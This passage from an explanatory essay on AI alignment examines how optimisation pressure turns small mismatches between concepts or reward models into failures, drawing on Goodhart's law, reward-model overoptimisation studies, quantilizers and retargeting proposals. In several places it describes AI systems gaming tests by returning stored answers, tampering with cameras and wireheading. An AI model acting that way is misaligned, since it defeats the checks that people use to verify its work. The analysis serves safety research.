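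For Carol's coin, the theorem's bound of 0.12 bits means that someone who knows the bias could still guess the majority side wrongly in up to 6% of draws. Four bits of selection multiply this by 16, to 96%, so the bound then guarantees almost nothing. The actual error rate is one in 79, and raising it to 100% would take 6.3 bits of selection.

Suppose someone keeps only the coins whose chance of heads is within 0.01 of one half. If every bias is equally likely, these are 2% of all coins, so the pressure is 5.6 bits. Knowing the bias then leaves 0.94 bits of uncertainty about the median, up from 0.041, and the best guess is wrong in 38% of draws. The bound, calculated from the actual error rate across all coins, is 63%. This selection comes fairly close to the worst case because 60% of all wrong guesses involve these nearly fair coins.

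Keeping the 2% of coins with the highest chance of heads applies the same pressure, measured in bits. Those coins land heads at least 98% of the time, so the majority of 1,000 flips is practically always heads and the guess is practically always right. An AI that selects for coins that land heads would therefore remove the mismatch, while an AI that selects for close contests would make it about thirty times more common.

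The table applies the bound to several of the earlier examples.

| Two versions of a concept | Disagree once in | Bits that could make every case a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias and the median of 1,000 flips | 79 | 6.3 |
| Bob's and Dana's latents for the cable | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| Which coin it was and the majority of ten flips | 1,100 | 10.1 |
| The direct translator and the human simulator | 10,000 | 13.3 |
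| Bob's constant and the received message | 10¹⁵ | 50 |

In the fourth row, a planner that chose at random among the recordings that get a yes from the human simulator would apply only about one bit of pressure, since half of all recordings show a diamond. It would encounter a disagreement about once in 5,000 recordings. The planner described earlier would encounter disagreements far more often, because it tampers with the cameras when that is the surest way to get a yes.

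Using the bound requires knowing d, which is hard when d is tiny. To keep disagreement below 1% after 20 bits of selection, d has to be below one in 100 million. Confirming that with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 300 million correctly labelled cases with no disagreements. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating such probabilities from a network's structure. If a disaster requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active 1% of the time, one might estimate its probability as 10⁻⁴⁰ without seeing it happen. So far, these methods haven't beaten baselines that use a form of sampling. The 10⁻⁴⁰ estimate also assumes the features are independent, and an AI that benefits from having them all active together would make that assumption false.

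### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to fail once someone optimises for it:

- *Regressional*: the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for the measure also selects for noise. A basketball team that picks players by height alone gets tall players, some of whom play badly.
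- *Extremal*: the measure tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. An instrument may read wind speed correctly until the wind exceeds what it was designed for.
- *Causal*: acting on the measure changes how it relates to the goal. A model of wind speed may show where to build a windmill, but building many there slows the wind.
- *Adversarial*: another agent exploits the measure for its own purposes. In a story about colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

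*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, describes the regressional kind as the easiest to deal with, because one can estimate how much of a high score is noise and discount it. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because ordinary cases show no sign of it.

The selection bound covers regressional and extremal failures as long as the AI is choosing among outcomes that could have occurred anyway. It gives much less protection against causal and adversarial failures, because an AI that builds something new, or an opponent who reacts to it, can produce situations that had practically no chance of arising before. If people measured d without those situations, they would be using the wrong value in the bound.

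### Why the damage can come late

A rare error can go unnoticed and then determine which outcomes an AI selects when it optimises. Suppose the true values of outcomes follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The AI's score for each outcome equals its true value, except that one outcome in 10,000, chosen at random, gets ten extra points.

| Outcomes kept | Pressure (bits) | Share with the error | Average true value |
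|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.01% | 0 |
| Best 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.1% | 1.75 |
| Best 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 1% | 2.64 |
| Best 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 10% | 3.06 |
| Best 1 in 5,000 | 12.3 | 50% | 1.98 |
| Best 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 | 100% | 0 |
| Best 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 100% | 2.67 |

The share of selected outcomes with the error follows the bound exactly, because the error always raises an outcome's score by enough for it to be selected. True value is highest in the table when one in ten selected outcomes has the error, and just over three more bits of selection remove the whole gain. True value then rises again, because once every selected outcome has the error's ten extra points, they differ only in true value. If the error subtracted ten points instead, it would be just as common without selection, but even mild selection would remove it.

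In recent work on language models, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise notes that adding a constant to every score does no harm, however large the constant, because the ranking stays the same. It also lists four possible results of selecting harder on an imperfect score, summarising 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. *Whether or Where?* (2026) studies systems that generate a fixed number of answers and keep the highest-scoring one. It estimates how an answer's true quality relates to its rank by score, and uses the result to decide when selecting from more answers would become risky. This seems more useful than an average error, since only the ranking affects which answer is selected, but it requires a set of answers whose true quality is already known.

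### What happened with learned rewards

The best-known experiments on this come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train one network, the *reward model*, to score answers as people would, and then train a language model to give answers that score well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examines how far one can train a language model against a reward model before the answers get worse.

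Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in their place. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and check smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised for the smaller models' scores. One method was to generate up to 60,000 answers and keep the one that the smaller model scored highest, which is about 16 bits of optimisation pressure. As optimisation increased, the gold model's score first rose and then fell.

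Let x be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised language model and the original. When the system kept the best of n answers, the gold score followed

R = x(α − βx)

where α and β depend on the reward model. With reinforcement learning it followed

R = x(α − β log x)

In the first formula, the score peaks at x = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the score began to fall. Gao and colleagues worked out the first formula from samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

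Noise alone can't explain the decline. If the small model's score were the gold score plus independent bell-shaped noise, the gold score would always rise with the small model's score, just more slowly. If the noise had a quarter of the variance of the gold score, each extra point on the small model's score would bring 0.8 points on the gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed most of the fall to extremal failures, in which the answers no longer resembled those in the training data. A reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

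*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for true quality and found that the second formula also fits methods that train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. It is less clear how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied this amount but didn't find an explicit law for its effect.

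These results show that selection can turn a modest error in the scorer into a harmful one, but they don't show that the language model has misunderstood what people want. Suppose a user asks a model for a program that passes certain tests, and the model writes one that recognises the tests and returns stored answers. If the model can explain, when asked, that the user didn't want this, then its concept of a working program is probably close enough to the user's, but it has been rewarded for something else. Gaming a test is therefore evidence of mistranslation only if the model also gets the intent wrong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a prompt change that raised a score for the quality of a model's explanations from 23% to 80% by getting the model to imitate the expected wording, while the model became no more precise at finding defects. The score was at fault,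 so the result doesn't show what the model understood.

### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

The harm an error does under strong selection depends on how often the error is very large. An error is *light-tailed* if large values become rare very quickly, as on a bell curve, and *heavy-tailed* if they stay relatively common, as with the sizes of earthquakes or fortunes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a score that is the sum of true value and an independent error. If the error is light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, then under mild conditions selecting for ever higher scores raises true value without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, the highest scores come almost entirely from the error, and average true value ends up no better than it would be without selection.

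Developers usually try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising the trained model for its KL divergence from the original. Kwa and colleagues proved that this may not work for heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t², so an error above 1,000 happens once in a million answers. If training makes such errors happen once in 1,000 answers, the average score rises by at least one point, but KL divergence increases by only about 0.01 bits. If the errors instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, making errors above 1,000 that frequent would add about 700 bits.

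Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models. The scores looked roughly bell-shaped on most samples, though one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. A search for text with unusually high scores found none high enough to offset the added KL divergence. This is reassuring about those two models, but ordinary sampling provides little evidence about the far tail, and Kwa and colleagues warned that the errors in future reward models could be heavy-tailed. Their results on successful optimisation also assume that errors are independent of true value, which they thought was probably untrue in practice.

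Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. If both are bell-shaped, then at high thresholds each extra point on the measure raises the goal by about

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

points on average. This is always positive when the error varies less than the goal. If the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the goal's, the figure lies between 0.91 and 1.11, whatever the covariance. So in a bell-shaped world a small mismatch stays harmless under any amount of selection, even if it is correlated with the goal. The measure does become useless for telling the selected outcomes apart, which is why Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign" and not entirely safe.

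They also give an example in which strong optimisation brings the goal close to zero. The error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is near zero. With one choice of settings, the goal averages 1 and the error 0.2 across all outcomes. Among the 1 in 126 outcomes that score highest on the measure (seven bits of optimisation), the goal still averages about 5.6. Among the top 1 in 40,000 (15 bits), it averages below 0.01. An earlier paper, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), found that the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores if the error's tail is heavier than the goal's.

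Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a pessimistic conclusion from such results. They argue that training never produces exactly the objective developers specify, because a network can't represent it perfectly, learns from limited data and stops before reaching the best solution. They also argue that nobody can state human intentions exactly. They want a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI, because one can't tell in advance where optimisation will start to do harm.

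Maier and colleagues argue convincingly that we don't know where the harm starts. In the example with the ten extra points, someone who judged by the average true value would have felt most confident shortly before the collapse. They also think a severe collapse is plausibly the default, but the theorems don't establish this. Small bell-shaped errors don't lead to collapse, and nobody knows what the tails of the errors look like in translations between human and AI concepts.

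### Choosing among the best instead of the very best

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting optimisation with a *quantilizer*, an AI that picks at random from the top few per cent of some ordinary range of actions, such as those a person might take (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). If it picks from the top 10%, its expected harm is at most ten times that of acting like the person, and if it picks from the top 1%, at most 100 times.

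Suppose a person doing a task would exploit a difference between two versions of a concept once in a million actions. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of that person's possible actions would do so at most once in 10,000. This is the selection bound again, with 6.6 bits of pressure for the top 1% and 3.3 bits for the top 10%. Quantilizing limits how much more likely any single action can become, while a limit on KL divergence constrains only an average, so quantilizing still works when errors are heavy-tailed.

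According to *when to use quantilization*, the approach suits designers who may forget to mention some kinds of failure but who wouldn't often cause those failures themselves. If the failures are already common in ordinary behaviour, a quantilizer that can make them 100 times as likely offers no protection. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason may be that the bound on each step compounds. If some harm takes ten steps and a quantilizer can make each step ten times as likely, it can make the whole sequence ten billion times as likely.

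Quantilizing also limits performance. One critic argued that a quantilizer with k bits of pressure does about as well as a perfect optimiser that has to describe its strategy in k bits. Finding a plan that almost no person would think of requires a large k, which weakens the guarantee.

### Pointing the AI at its own concept

Some optimists reply that the trouble with reward models comes from optimising a measure outside the AI. Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes a way to avoid this, under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers would find the AI's internal concept for what they want and the internal process it uses to search for plans, and connect the two. The AI would then aim at what it understands by the concept, with no separate score to exploit.

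This would remove one source of error, because an AI that understood what a user wanted from a program would no longer have a reason to game the tests. But d in the bound also covers differences between the AI's concepts and ours. If the AI's concept of a tree includes sprouting stumps and ours doesn't, and stumps are easier to produce than trees, an AI aimed at its own concept will produce stumps and believe that it is doing what we asked. The AI also has to estimate which plans will satisfy its concept, and a search through many plans favours those whose chances of success it overestimates.

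Wentworth warned that aiming a superintelligence at not quite the right target would be fatal, and he didn't claim that the method was safe enough for one. He thought a human intention might be easier to express in the AI's terms than human values would be. According to *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, even if a weak form of the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, the concepts people care about might exist inside an AI but be very fuzzy.

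Other critics doubt that there will be a general search process to retarget. A strong chess program, for example, gets much of its strength from knowledge about which positions win, and most of that knowledge would be useless if the goal were to keep as many pawns as possible. Wentworth answered that people take on new tasks all the time, so they must have some search process that can change its target. *Searching for Goals* describes a test on a small agent in a toy environment. The researchers could partly redirect the agent's immediate reactions but found no long-term planning to redirect. This is only weak evidence against the proposal, because a more capable AI may well do more planning.

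### Concepts that leave many traces

A second reply is that natural latents are hard to fake because they are redundant. An AI would have to falsify the evidence in several separate parts of the world to make a concept look true without making it true.

The coins in the bag support this. Suppose someone flips the chosen coin in three batches of ten. The majority in one batch points to the wrong coin about once in 1,100 draws, but all three majorities do so only about once in 460 million. Making every case a disagreement would then take nearly 29 bits of optimisation pressure instead of ten.

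Carol's coins gain much less from extra traces. If she flips a coin in three batches of 1,000, all three majorities disagree with the coin's bias about once in 750 draws. If the errors were independent, this would happen less than once in 490,000 draws. The errors tend to occur together because a nearly fair coin makes every batch unreliable. So extra traces help much more with concepts that have clear gaps between their values than with concepts whose values shade into one another.

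An AI can also cause several errors at once. Someone who steals a diamond has to deal with the camera, the guard and the insurance records separately, but an AI that controls the network behind all three might need only one action. A reader of *Why Care About Natural Latents?* raised a related worry about wireheading, in which a system tampers with its own reward signal instead of doing its task. Redundancy means that different parts of the world gave the same evidence while people were learning the concept, but it doesn't guarantee that they will still do so when something benefits from making them all wrong.

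One could also train an AI to do well on every plausible version of a concept at once. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a method that trains an AI against a set of measures that correlate well enough with the true reward. Applied to translation, this would make the AI avoid using sprouting stumps as trees, because some versions of "tree" exclude them. The method protects against a dangerous case only if the set includes a version that classifies that case correctly.

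### Renewing the translation

People could also correct the translation as the AI learns. Suppose two versions of a concept disagree in one case in 1,000. After twelve bits of selection without correction, the bound on how often they disagree is useless. If people instead stop after every four bits and restore the disagreement rate to one in 1,000 among the outcomes then typical, the rate never exceeds 1.6%.

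Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula for reinforcement learning that if k rounds of new feedback divide the distance x equally, the final gold score rises by βx log k. New feedback therefore reduces the losses that the β term represents, mainly the extremal ones, but not ordinary regressional error. They assumed that α and β would stay the same from round to round, which nobody had tested.

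Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small models. In each round, a larger reward model judged new answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new reward model on the results. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round. Keeping all the earlier data and adding the new data to it worked best. For most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method they tried.

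This is decent evidence that renewal helps, but the judge in the experiment was a fixed model that was right by definition. People shown a recording from a tampered camera will label it incorrectly, and repeated renewal will teach the AI their mistake more thoroughly. An AI that acts faster than people can check also applies more bits of optimisation between renewals.

### How much each use exposes the translation

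Different uses of the same translation could put very different amounts of optimisation pressure on it. The table shows how rare disagreement must be before optimisation for the bound to guarantee that it stays below 1% afterwards. The amounts of pressure are only illustrative.

| Use | Pressure (bits) | Disagreement must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Reading an AI's internal state | 0 | 1 in 100 |
| Giving it an instruction | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
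| Setting a target for a strong search | 50 | 1 in 10¹⁷ |

Reading an AI's state puts no optimisation pressure on the translation if nobody selects cases based on what the reading shows. A translation that is right 99% of the time then keeps that accuracy. Researchers could read an AI's state this way with many of the approximate matches that the theorems guarantee.

Following an instruction involves some optimisation, because the AI compares plans and picks one that fits its understanding of the words. But the person who gave the instruction can check the result, and the AI can ask about doubtful cases. If someone asks for ten trees and gets nine trees and a stump, they can complain. Checking the result helps less when the plan can't be undone.

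There is little opportunity to correct a target given to a strong search, and no one could verify by testing that two concepts disagree in fewer than one in 10¹⁷ cases. Anyone who sets such a target needs another reason to think the search won't favour cases where the concepts disagree, such as evidence that the errors are small and light-tailed.

Developers can optimise for a reading of a model's internal state without intending to. If they train 1,000 models and release the one whose internal state looks most honest, they have applied about ten bits of optimisation pressure to their translation of "honest". If they train a model directly on the reading, they may apply far more, and they can no longer infer from the reading what they could when they first checked it.
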